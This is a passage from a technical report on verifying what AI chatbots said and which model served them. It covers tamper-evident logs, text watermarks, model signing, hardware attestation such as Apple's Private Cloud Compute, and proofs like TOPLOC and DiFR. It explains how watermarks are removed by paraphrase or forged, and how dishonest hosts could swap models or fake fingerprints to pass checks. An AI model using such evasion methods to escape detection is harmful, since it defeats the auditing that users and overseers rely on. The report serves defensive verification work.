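| System prompt, plus the user's saved instructions | Had someone told the model to quote at length? |
| Settings, such as temperature | Was this a likely answer or a freak? |
| Full text of every turn, with any pages the software fetched | Did the user paste in the article? Did the text come from training or from the web? |

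The last row would settle most of the argument about Exhibit J, because the log would contain the pasted excerpt and a judge could compare it with the answer. The row also separates the lawsuit's claim about copying articles to train the model from its claim about copying them from the web while answering.

The account code is also relevant to the charge of manipulated prompts, but anonymisers tend to remove it. Replacing it with a random code lets an expert see that one person sent hundreds of near-identical requests without learning who it was, though linking a person's chats also makes that person easier to identify.

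Interpreting even a complete log requires knowing what its fields mean. OpenAI told the plaintiffs in March 2025 that it did not "have documentation detailing the meaning of all the fields in conversation logs".

A log should also reveal tampering. If the company numbers the entries and links them by hash, as git does with commits, then deleting entry 5,000 makes the numbers jump from 4,999 to 5,001, and rewriting it breaks the link to the next entry. A company that holds the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so it has to give the newest hash to an outsider every day, for example by publishing it in a transparency log. It then cannot change entries more than a day old without detection.

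Users should still be able to delete chats. The company can then erase the text and keep the number, the time and the hash. It should add a random value to the text before hashing it and erase that value too, or someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. An investigator would then know how many chats had been deleted and when. Had OpenAI's logs worked this way, Wang could have asked whether deletions jumped after the Times sued. A jump would not prove that people who had used ChatGPT to get around the paywall were trying to hide it, but it would have given her firmer evidence than a hypothetical.

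### Why a screenshot proves little

Most accusations about what a chatbot said come as screenshots. Anyone can use a web browser's developer tools to change the text of ChatGPT's answer on the page and then take a screenshot. The image will have no trace of editing, because the text was changed before the screenshot was taken.

Even an unaltered screenshot usually omits the earlier turns, the saved instructions and the system prompt, so the viewer can't tell whether the user had told the model what to say. It also rarely includes the exact model version. A link to a copy of the conversation on the provider's site is better evidence because the accuser can't alter the copy, but the provider can take it down.

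### Watermarks: tracing text without a log

A text watermark, the hidden pattern that can make an honest host fail an audit, also lets a detector recognise a provider's text later without any stored conversation. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known scheme in use, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

In a simplified version, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to calculate a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin flips. The model draws two candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. If one scores 1 and the other 0, the software picks the one that scored 1. If the scores tie, it picks one at random.

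When the two candidate tokens differ, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, because it scores 0 only if both do. Ordinary text scores 1 half the time. Readers don't notice the difference, because the key changes which tokens win from one place to the next and favours no particular word overall. SynthID-Text runs many of these rounds for each token, a process called tournament sampling.

The detector recalculates the scores and counts the 1s. If G of the n tokens score 1, it computes

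z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which measures how far the count is above what chance would give. Here is what happens when the watermarked text scores 1 exactly three-quarters of the time:

| Length in tokens | Tokens that score 1 | z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (a sentence) | 9 | 1.7 | 7% |
| 48 (a short paragraph) | 36 | 3.5 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 200 (several paragraphs) | 150 | 7.1 | 1 in 2 trillion |

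If a school ran the detector on 10,000 sentences that its pupils had written themselves, about 730 would score as high as the watermarked one. Requiring a stricter result, such as 11 of 12, would cut false alarms to about 0.3%, but the detector would then catch only 16% of the watermarked sentences. No setting works well for a single sentence, because 12 coin flips hold too little information.

In a live test covering nearly 20 million responses, Google added the watermark to some of Gemini's answers and compared users' feedback on answers with and without it. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02%, which is within the range of chance. Human raters who compared answers side by side also found no loss of quality, and the watermark was easier to detect than those of comparable methods. These results support the claim that a company can watermark a popular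 chatbot without annoying its users. They are not evidence about text that someone has tried to disguise.

Rewriting does a lot of damage to the watermark. SynthID-Text bases each score on the previous four tokens as well as the current one, so replacing one token spoils its own score and the next four. Replacing one token in ten turns half the scores in a 200-token passage back into coin flips, which lowers the expected count from 150 to 125 and z from 7.1 to 3.5. Replacing one in five, evenly spaced, removes the signal entirely. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing and paraphrasing weaken the watermark.

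Longer text can compensate to some extent. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested a related scheme on text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, they could still detect the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, which is much longer than a typical pasted paragraph.

Watermarks can be forged, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them in a dispute. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) spent under $50 to work out enough of several schemes' hidden rules to write text that carried a company's watermark without using its model. They succeeded more than 80% of the time. A shocking paragraph that tests positive could therefore have been written by someone trying to frame the company.

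Watermarks would have been close to useless to the Times. When a model recites an article it has memorised, it is almost certain of each next word, so the two candidates are nearly always the same and the key rarely affects the choice. If the model gives the right word a 99% probability, the candidates differ about 2% of the time and the share of 1s rises only from 50% to 50.5%. In the simplified scheme, the detector would need roughly 90,000 tokens, the length of a novel, to reach a z of 3. Even a strong result would identify only the company whose key marked the text, not the user, the date or the prompt. Anyone who wants to run the test also has to ask the company for the key or for access to its detector.

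OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but was still weighing whether to release it, partly because users could defeat the watermark by rewording the text with another model.

### What keeping the chats costs

Searching stored conversations detects rewritten AI text much more reliably than watermarks do. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested a method in which a provider stores everything its model writes, then searches the store for passages with a similar meaning. In a store of 15 million texts, the method found 80% to 97% of the paraphrased ones while wrongly flagging 1% of human writing. It works only if the provider keeps every user's output.

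The Times case gives some idea of how many unrelated people's conversations are searched to find a few relevant ones. According to PPC Land, the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations in their opening reports. That is about 1.6 million conversations for each alleged regurgitation, nearly all of them from people who had never asked about the Times.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who uses OpenAI's privacy complaint against it: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". He has a point, since a court can't order a company to hand over chats it never kept. But a company that deleted everything after 30 days would be very hard to hold to account, because nobody could check a claim that copying was rare.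 Some laws now set minimum periods for keeping logs (see "What the law makes developers record and report").

Part of the conflict is easy to solve. If a man says that ChatGPT told him to stop taking his heart medicine, only his own conversation matters. OpenAI could give him a signed copy and keep only a hash. He could then prove years later what ChatGPT had told him, and he would decide whether anyone else read the conversation.

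That doesn't work for the Times, because its claim is about how often ChatGPT copies its articles across all users. A neutral expert could run the search on OpenAI's own machines and release only the matches, so no one would have to trust OpenAI to do it. The plaintiffs would still want to argue over what counts as a match, and they would have to read some of the near misses to judge them.

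## Signed model files and servers that prove what they run

A chat log can name the model that answered, but the company fills in the name. To check it, an outsider must be able to recognise the genuine model files, which model signing makes possible, and tell which files a server is running, which attestation makes possible.

### Signing a folder of files

People who run open-weight models themselves usually download them from a hub such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, where an uploader can use a familiar name. In the Open Source Security Foundation podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said security researchers have uploaded malicious models called Llama to demonstrate this. He also described interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with a saved copy of the half-trained model. Nobody can find such changes by reading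 the weights.

Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer developed a tool for signing model files through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Google (2025) announced the first stable version in April. In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) published the signature format as a standard that any software could follow, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains most of the procedure.

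1. Hash every file. A model is a folder containing the weights, often split across several files, along with settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The tool can hash files in parallel and break very large ones into pieces.
2. List the hashes. The tool writes each file's name next to its hash and puts the list into a standard form, so the same folder always produces the same list.
3. Sign the list. One signature covers the whole list. It goes into a separate file, so the model files stay as they are. The developer can sign with a company certificate, a plain key or Sigstore, an open-source signing service.
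4. Record the signature. With Sigstore, the developer proves who they are, for example through a company login, and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the certificate and the signature in a public transparency log.
5. Verify before loading. The user's tool checks the signature, hashes the files on the disk again and compares the results with the list. If any file differs, the check fails.

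Signing the whole list matters because the weights only partly determine an answer. If a hospital downloaded a model and checked only the weights, someone could edit the settings file to make the model run at a much higher temperature, and the check would still pass. Checking every file against the signed list would detect the edit.

The public log guards against a dishonest insider. An engineer who can sign for a company might sign a doctored model and give it to a single customer, and the customer's check would pass because the signature is valid. But signing also adds an entry to the log, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the company can watch the log for models it never released. Google goes further and says that, with the log, "any user would get the exact same model". That depends on somebody reading the log, because the doctored model passes every check until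 then.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, which Google owns, began signing models in a trial described in OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). It signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checks the signature on its own servers. IBM signed all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing "an experimental feature".

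The public log is optional, and NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions for checking their newest models don't use it. IBM's instructions relied on Sigstore up to Granite 4.2, but from Granite 5.0 on they rely on an ordinary certificate from DigiCert. Someone who stole a company's signing key could therefore sign a doctored model without leaving a public trace.

NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from the same service that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. IBM publishes the expected certificate fingerprints on its own website but distributes the Granite models through Hugging Face, so an attacker would have to break into both.

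Few people are likely to check a model's signature unless their software does it for them. In July 2026 Maruseac was still hoping that PyTorch, a common program for running models, would one day block a model from loading if its signature check failed. He also wanted signature checks in tools such as Ollama, which downloads a model the first time a user's script needs it. NVIDIA's serving software automatically checks downloads for errors, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* lists the signature check as a separate step.

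The method works on any folder. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies it to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, and a company could sign its system prompts the same way. If xAI had signed its Grok prompts through Sigstore, each published edit would have had a log entry with a date that xAI couldn't set itself.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on a model's files shows who signed them and that they have not changed since. The Pentagon could have used one to check part of its claim against Anthropic (see "The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery").

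A signature doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Google says users can trust a signed model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy". If someone planted a backdoor during training, the developer would sign it along with the rest of the model. An insider could also alter the model between training and signing, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before it publishes.

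The signer of a model file may not be its developer. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs what it publishes, so the badge means that this is the copy NVIDIA released. Checking whether it matches what Meta released requires a hash or signature from Meta.

The Coalition for Secure AI wants developers to sign further statements, such as which dataset they used or how a model scored on a test. A developer could also sign a statement that model B is a quantized copy of model A, which would help in disputes over hosts that serve quantized models. As with signed receipts, these claims can be false. The current format needs a separate file for each statement, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of them. Maruseac's group plans to combine them in version 2. Its first idea was to sign each line of a single document separately,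 but then somebody could delete a line without anyone noticing.

Signed model files don't help a customer who never receives the files. A host can display Meta's valid signature for the full-precision Llama weights on its website and still answer every request with a 4-bit copy.

### How a server proves what it loaded

Attestation requires a processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the server's owner cannot read or alter. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it, and the software can hash the model's weights as it loads them. The chip signs these hashes and a public encryption key, whose private half stays inside the protected area. The user's device checks that the chip's certificate comes from the maker, looks up the hashes in a published list, and encrypts the request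 with the public key.

Encrypting requests so that only the attested server can read them matters as much as the signature. Otherwise, a dishonest host could run the promised model on one server, show that server's attestation to every customer, and send their requests to cheaper machines.

Signing and attestation work well together for open-weight models. If Meta signs the list of hashes for Llama and a host's server attests to the weights it loaded, a customer's software can compare the two. The comparison would immediately catch a host that quantized the weights, with no need for 200-prompt audits, which miss some substitutes. It would also catch a host that swapped the model for only one request in 100, because every request would go to a server that had passed the check.

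The customer still has to know what the attested software does. A program could load the right weights, report their hash correctly, and still send some requests to another model. Cai and colleagues, who favour attestation over statistical tests, therefore call for open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute model hashes.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple built the best-known example, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), to protect privacy rather than to settle disputes about models. Apple devices handle simpler AI tasks themselves and send harder ones to PCC servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described the design in 2024.

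Apple records the hashes of each new release of its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) server software in an append-only log before using it. A PCC server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add code while it is running. When a user asks for something too hard for the phone, the phone prepares a request containing the prompt, the chosen model and the settings. Apple's load balancer, which spreads traffic across the machines, suggests a small group of servers. The phone checks their certificates, compares their attested hashes with the log and encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.

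This design takes some of the choices at issue in earlier disputes out of the company's hidden systems. OpenAI's safety router ran on OpenAI's servers and chose the model that replaced GPT-4o. On PCC the phone names the model, and any router that overrode the phone would have to be in software that Apple has promised to publish. Apple would also find it hard to give one particular user a different model, because another company's relay hides the phone's internet address and the request contains nothing that identifies the user.

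Apple publishes the software image for each release so that outsiders can study what the hashes represent. Apple may take up to 90 days to publish it, so a release can handle users' requests for weeks before anyone outside the company has examined it. The log entry still commits Apple to the original image, because Apple can't later publish a cleaned-up version with the same hash.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let a researcher with a recent Mac list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download a release and start it in a simulated server. The researcher can then modify and debug the software. Apple has also published the source code of some parts, including the code that builds and checks the attestations. It pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks on PCC. The reward most relevant to model substitution is up to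 $100,000 for getting a server to run code that its attestation doesn't cover.

Researchers can run only demonstration models in the simulated server, not the models that answer iPhone users. They can study how the software handles a request, but they can't judge how good the production model is or whether it has got worse. Apple says the model files have the same protection against tampering as the code, but its promise of public inspection covers the software. In 2026 Apple adopted new models built with technology from Google's Gemini. A phone's check should pass both before and after such a change, because Apple approves the software both times.

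PCC is also a poor source of evidence about past answers. The servers delete a user's data after replying and have no general-purpose logging. Apple therefore could not hand over 20 million conversations, as a court ordered OpenAI to do, for use in measuring how often the model copies newspaper articles. To show what PCC answered, a user would need a copy from their own device.

### The same design on Google's servers

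Apple announced on June 8, 2026, that PCC would expand to Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new models needed NVIDIA chips for demanding tasks. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company adapted PCC's design to machines it does not build or own.

| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
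| Protected hardware | Apple's own chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip |
| Who holds the machines | Apple | Google |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| Tracking the machines | Photographs of components, tamper switches and an outside observer | An append-only ledger of every machine |
| Who vouches for the software a server runs | Apple | At least two independent chip makers, for parts that could leak user data |
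| Access for researchers | A simulated server on a Mac | Apple promised access to live servers in a research mode |

Apple did not have all the protections in place in June and said it would add them gradually over the summer test period. Google Cloud says it and Apple built the underlying host software as open source so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

Google also sells the underlying technology, which it calls Confidential Computing, to other customers. They get a signed statement from the hardware and an encrypted area for their software, but not the rest of Apple's system: the public log, the published images, and a phone that won't send a request without checking them. Apple says nobody had previously combined such parts into a complete system that could work at global scale. It has an interest in making that claim, but the extra parts do matter. If a host doesn't publish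 a list of approved hashes, a customer can confirm that a genuine NVIDIA chip signed the statement and still not know what the hashes mean.

### What protection costs

Cai and colleagues measured how running a model this way affects performance. They served Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip, with and without the protected mode, first with one request at a time and then with 64 at once.

| Measure | Requests at once | Protected | Unprotected | Cost |
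|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% |

A busy provider cares most about the last row, because it sells tokens and runs many requests together. At that rate, a provider with 100 fully used chips would need about three more to produce the same output. The 16% delay is 11 thousandths of a second, which no user would notice.

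The model was small and fitted on one chip, so the test can't show what happens when a provider spreads a very large model over many chips. In a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues cite, run on the same generation of NVIDIA chips, the protected mode slowed most requests by less than 7%, and the slowdown approached zero for larger models and longer texts. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the graphics chip.

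The extra engineering work may be a bigger burden than the extra computing. Apple left remote logins and ordinary debugging tools out of PCC, because an engineer who could log in could also read users' requests. When something breaks, Apple's staff see only a fixed set of measurements. A PCC-style system would have given Anthropic's engineers even less information when they were looking for the 2025 faults. Attestation wouldn't have revealed those faults, because a server running software with a compiler bug still attests correctly to the software it is running.

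### Trusting the chip maker

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that attestation moves trust from the company running the service to the company that made the hardware. This helps when they are different companies. A reseller that swaps GPT-5 for a cheaper model can't forge NVIDIA's signature, and NVIDIA has little reason to help it.

Attestation gives users much less assurance when the company that certifies the hardware also runs the server. Days after Apple announced PCC, the security consultancy Trail of Bits objected in its commentary *PCC* (2024) that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", which limits what the system guarantees to users. Apple makes the chip, certifies it, runs the server and writes the phone software that does the checking. In principle, it could certify a machine running software other than what it claims.

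Apple can reply that the deception would have to survive a lot of scrutiny. An outside observer monitors the checks on new servers, anyone can examine the log, and the published source code includes the part of the phone's software that enforces the rule. A secret exception would probably need help from several teams and could come to light at any time. Apple has a stronger answer for the Google Cloud version, because Apple writes the software and Google holds the machines. Google can't change the software without failing the phone's check, and Apple can't use its own chips to certify a false measurement. Users still depend on Apple to decide which software its phones accept. People who don't want to trust any chip maker need a mathematical proof, which is described in "Proofs that a given model produced a given answer".

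Researchers have also shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of some such chips. Apple planned for skilled attackers who do this. Each phone encrypts its request for only a few servers, so one compromised machine could read only a small share of the traffic, and the attacker couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it. Those measures help against a burglar or a spy. But in a dispute over a swapped model, the suspect is the operator, who has sole control of the machines for years and could tamper with all of them. An outside inspection of the servers would help more against that than any feature of the chip.

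### Hashes that mean nothing to outsiders

An open-weight model is easy to recognise because anyone can hash the published files. If OpenAI's servers attested to the weights of GPT-6 Astra, customers would get a 64-character hash but have no published files to compare it with. The hash could belong to the full model or to a quantized copy, and only OpenAI could tell which.

Customers could still check whether such a hash changed over time, or compare it with one another's. Most usefully, a testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could print the hash of the model it had examined, as the hospital's lab did. Anyone could then check whether the servers were running the tested model, without seeing the weights.

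The testing body would have to hash the file itself or watch somebody do it. If the company told the testers which hash belonged to their model, it could give them the hash of the cheaper model.

### Long lists

Providers change their software often, and every change produces a new hash. Suppose a company serves six models on three kinds of chip and updates each combination twice a week. It would add 6 × 3 × 2 × 52 = 1,872 entries to its log every year, and no researcher would study that many releases. A phone that accepts anything in the log would then accept software that nobody outside the company had looked at.

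Researchers don't have to read everything, though, because most releases differ only slightly from the one before and software can pick out the differences. The company doesn't know in advance which release someone will examine, and it can't remove an entry from the log afterwards. The chance of an inspection can therefore discourage cheating, somewhat as it does with tax audits. The company does have to retire old entries, since otherwise a server could go back to a release with a known flaw and still pass.

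A server might hash its program at startup and then fetch the system prompt from a database. The attested hash would be the same whatever the prompt contained, so an edit like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa would pass the check. The server could also include a hash of the prompt in the attestation, but then every prompt edit would add an entry to the list of hashes.

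## Proofs that a given model produced a given answer

Attestation moves a customer's trust from the company running the server to the company that made the chip. Someone who trusts neither has to check the calculation. If the weights are public, the obvious way is to run the same model on the same request and compare the answers. A match is good evidence that the host ran that model, but a mismatch is almost no evidence that it didn't, because servers running the same model often give different answers.

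### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Part of the variation is deliberate, because above temperature zero the software draws each token at random. Two runs therefore differ unless they share a seed, the starting number for generating the random-looking draws. The rest comes from rounding errors, which vary with the hardware and how busy the server is, and can change an answer even at temperature zero.

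Many servers keep a model's intermediate numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, which holds only two or three significant decimal digits. Chips usually do long sums in a more precise format, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't remove them.

Mixture-of-experts models add a further cause. They send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Each expert has limited capacity, so other people's requests in the same batch can affect which experts handle a token, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

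Thinking Machines showed that special software can remove most of this variation on one fixed type of machine, and a checker could then require an exact match. But hosts use different chips and software, and reproducible arithmetic can be slow. Song cites a system called Verde, in which it slows a single graphics chip by 58% to 98%.

Most practical checks therefore feed the question and the host's answer together into a trusted copy of the model and examine what it calculates at each position, rather than generating the answer again. In an ordinary rerun, one different token at position 50 changes everything after it. Here the checker continues with the host's token, so the comparison at position 51 is still fair. This is also faster, because a model can read all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but has to write them one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain at three to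 five times as many tokens per second.

### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the calculation

For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a model produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. Two honest runs of the same model give nearly the same activations, and a different model gives quite different ones. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token, so a host would have to send the checker about 8 kilobytes per token to share them all. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) shrinks them to a small fingerprint.

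1. Once every 32 tokens, the host finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer and notes their positions and values. Rounding affects large values least.
2. The host calculates a polynomial, a formula whose curve passes through all 128 points. It sends only the formula's 128 coefficients and one extra number, which take up 258 bytes. The full activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.
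3. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the text, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the host's.

A computer stores such a number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. For bf16, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree. Ong and colleagues measured how many exponents differed in honest and dishonest cases.

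| What the host did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other chips or with other software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

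Comparing the mantissas also identified every host that used bf16 where the checker used 32-bit numbers. Overall, the method caught every alteration with no false positives. That result is slightly optimistic, because Ong and colleagues set the limits after studying the errors in the same experiments. But the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a lot of room for variation on hardware they didn't test.

TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, and they expect slight retraining or minor edits to the prompt to be much harder to detect.

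A host can also generate the answer with a cheap model, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and send the genuine fingerprints from that run. This would save money because processing existing text costs less than generating it. Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof that someone could reconstruct the activations from the text, but not that the model wrote it.

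### DiFR: sharing the random numbers

DiFR can check who wrote the text because the host and the checker use the same seed. Many servers choose each token with a method called Gumbel-Max. The model gives every possible token a score ℓ, the software adds random noise g multiplied by the temperature T, and the token with the highest total wins:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The seed determines the noise added to each score, so a checker who knows the seed can calculate the same totals. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model scores "red" at 3.0 and "blue" at 2.5. If the seed gives noise of −0.2 for "red" and 0.9 for "blue", the totals are 2.8 and 3.4, and an honest host must write "blue". Rounding might change 3.4 to 3.39, but "blue" would still have the higher total. If the host wrote "red", the checker records a gap of 0.6. The test averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with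 the average for machines known to run the model correctly.

More than 98% of an honest host's tokens match the checker's exactly, but a host with a small fault often matches on more than 95%, so the test needs a lot of text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with up to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. For 4-bit weights, 300 tokens were enough to detect the change with a score above 0.999, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Detecting that a host stored the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

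The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test measures only how probable the host's tokens were under the genuine model, much as the rank-based test for resellers does. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this simpler test by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model until its average probability matched the genuine one. The seed-based test still caught the quantized model, because the seed left the host no choice among plausible answers.

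A second version of DiFR compares activations, as TOPLOC does. The host multiplies each list of activations by a random matrix that the checker also has. This reduces thousands of numbers to as few as two while roughly preserving the distance between lists. This version detected 4-bit weights within 2 tokens. The table shows how much data per token each method needed to score 0.999 at detecting 8-bit working memory.

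| Model | Chips | DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Same for host and checker | 0.31 bytes | 0.63 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Same for host and checker | 0.28 bytes | 0.56 bytes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Different | 7.25 bytes | 32 bytes |

Even in the bottom row, DiFR needs only about 7 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The row matters more for what it shows about hardware. When the two sides used different chips, the checker had to allow for larger differences between honest runs, so the seed-based test sometimes missed that a host of the Qwen model had set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0. One common program for running models differed from the reference as much as the 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether that counts as noise. Customers and hosts face the same judgment when they set the allowance ε.

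For both versions, a checker needs the weights and the full prompt. The version that compares tokens also requires the seed. A customer can already test a host of an open-weight model by requesting answers at temperature zero, where no seed is needed because there is no random draw. Karvonen and colleagues did this with several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. A dishonest host could run the genuine model for temperature-zero requests and a different one for other requests, so this test is best at finding honest mistakes.

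Only Anthropic could check Claude this way. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's token-picking software took weeks to find. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault, in which the software picked 1% of tokens at random from the top few candidates rather than by the model's probabilities. The seed-based test easily detected this fault in Llama 3.1 8B. A company that regularly replayed a small sample of its live answers on a trusted machine might catch such a bug much sooner, without interpreting users' complaints.

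### TensorCommitments: commit first, open later

All these checks require someone to run the model again, and running a strong open model takes expensive machines. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, designed a scheme for a customer with an ordinary computer. Their example is a hospital workstation that sends a medical record to a model in the cloud.

The host runs the model, saves the activations from every layer and turns them into polynomials. It sends the answer with a short commitment to all the activations. The hospital waits for the commitment before naming certain layers, because a host that knew the layers in advance could calculate only those honestly. The host then has to reveal values from those layers, each with a small proof that it is the value the host committed to. The hospital checks the values against the public model.

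If a host alters one layer of a 32-layer model and the hospital picks four layers at random, the hospital has a 12.5% chance of picking the altered one. If the host alters 16 layers, the chance of picking at least one is about 95%, because the chance of missing them all is (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 0.05. Baser and colleagues choose the layers with the most influence on the answer, which improves the odds of catching an attack aimed at those layers. But if a host can predict the choice, it can cheat in the other layers.

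For the LLaMA2 model, the scheme added 0.97% to the time a host takes to answer. The customer's check took 0.12% of the answer time, or about 12 milliseconds for a ten-second answer.

In return, the customer has to accept a weaker guarantee and trust whoever sets up the system. That party generates the system's public settings from a secret number and has to keep the number hidden, because a host that learned it could forge the proofs. The model also has to be public. The cryptography guarantees only that the host cannot change a value after committing to it, so a host could still commit to the activations of a cheaper model. Baser and colleagues say that such checks "do not establish provenance". The evidence about which model ran comes from comparing the revealed layers with the genuine model, and the chance of missing a fault depends on which layers the customer picks.

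Commitments can also help customers check a bill. Companies charge for reasoning tokens that customers never see. Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a system in which the provider commits to a fingerprint of each hidden token so that the customer can verify how many there were. CoIn also checks for filler unrelated to the question, and its designers report that it catches up to 94.7% of cheating. It can't confirm that the contracted model wrote the tokens.

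### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost in 2024

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check a closed model's calculation without seeing its weights. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists three properties of these proofs. An honest prover can convince an honest checker, a dishonest prover can't convince anyone of a false statement, and the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

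Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a host says that W times X equals Y, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication again in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of 4,096 numbers, r, and test whether

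W(Xr) = Yr

Checking the claimed matrix product Y with a random vector r, a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm, takes about 50 million steps. If even one number in Y is wrong, the check will almost certainly expose it. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier hardware-based scheme that used this algorithm. Zero-knowledge systems use related shortcuts, but the checker never sees the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights beforehand and proves each answer against it.

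Models also contain steps other than multiplication and addition. *NanoZK* (2026), which builds its proofs one layer at a time, identifies these steps as the hard part. Engineers usually replace them with look-up tables and do the rest in whole numbers, which a proof system handles better than rounded decimals. The resulting proof covers a whole-number copy of the model, which can give different answers from the model customers use. Song cites a recent system whose copy chose the same token as the 32-bit original only about 85% of the time. An honest provider would often be unable to prove its real answer.

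The main obstacle in 2024 was computing time. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B, and 986 seconds to produce the commitment to the model's weights. Ong and colleagues multiplied both figures by 2,000 tokens and got about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the rest. They describe the 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but Karvonen and colleagues and Song both describe it as the time to make one. The 23 days is probably too high, because a provider should have to commit to the same weights only once. Even without the commitments, a long answer that took a minute to write could have taken more than two weeks to prove.

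### What FlashProve-Next proves

FlashProve-Next (Song, November 2026) is a proof system for closed models. The provider's normal software, running in its normal number format, records the intermediate values while the model writes an answer. Afterwards, a second program makes the proof. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer using the request, the visible answer and the provider's published commitment, called the model_id.

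The proof establishes that the provider has a record of a calculation, and that three things are true of the record.

1. It fits the configuration committed in the model_id, which includes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.
2. It produces this visible answer to this request, with any hidden instructions and reasoning taken into account.
3. The share of the computation that falls outside the tolerance for rounding is below a public threshold, σ, and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below another, ρ.

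The tolerance applies to one small step at a time. For each step the proof examines, it computes the correct result from the real inputs, along with the largest error that honest rounding could cause, and tests whether the real output is within that error of the correct result. Errors can't build up over thousands of steps, so the provider doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model.

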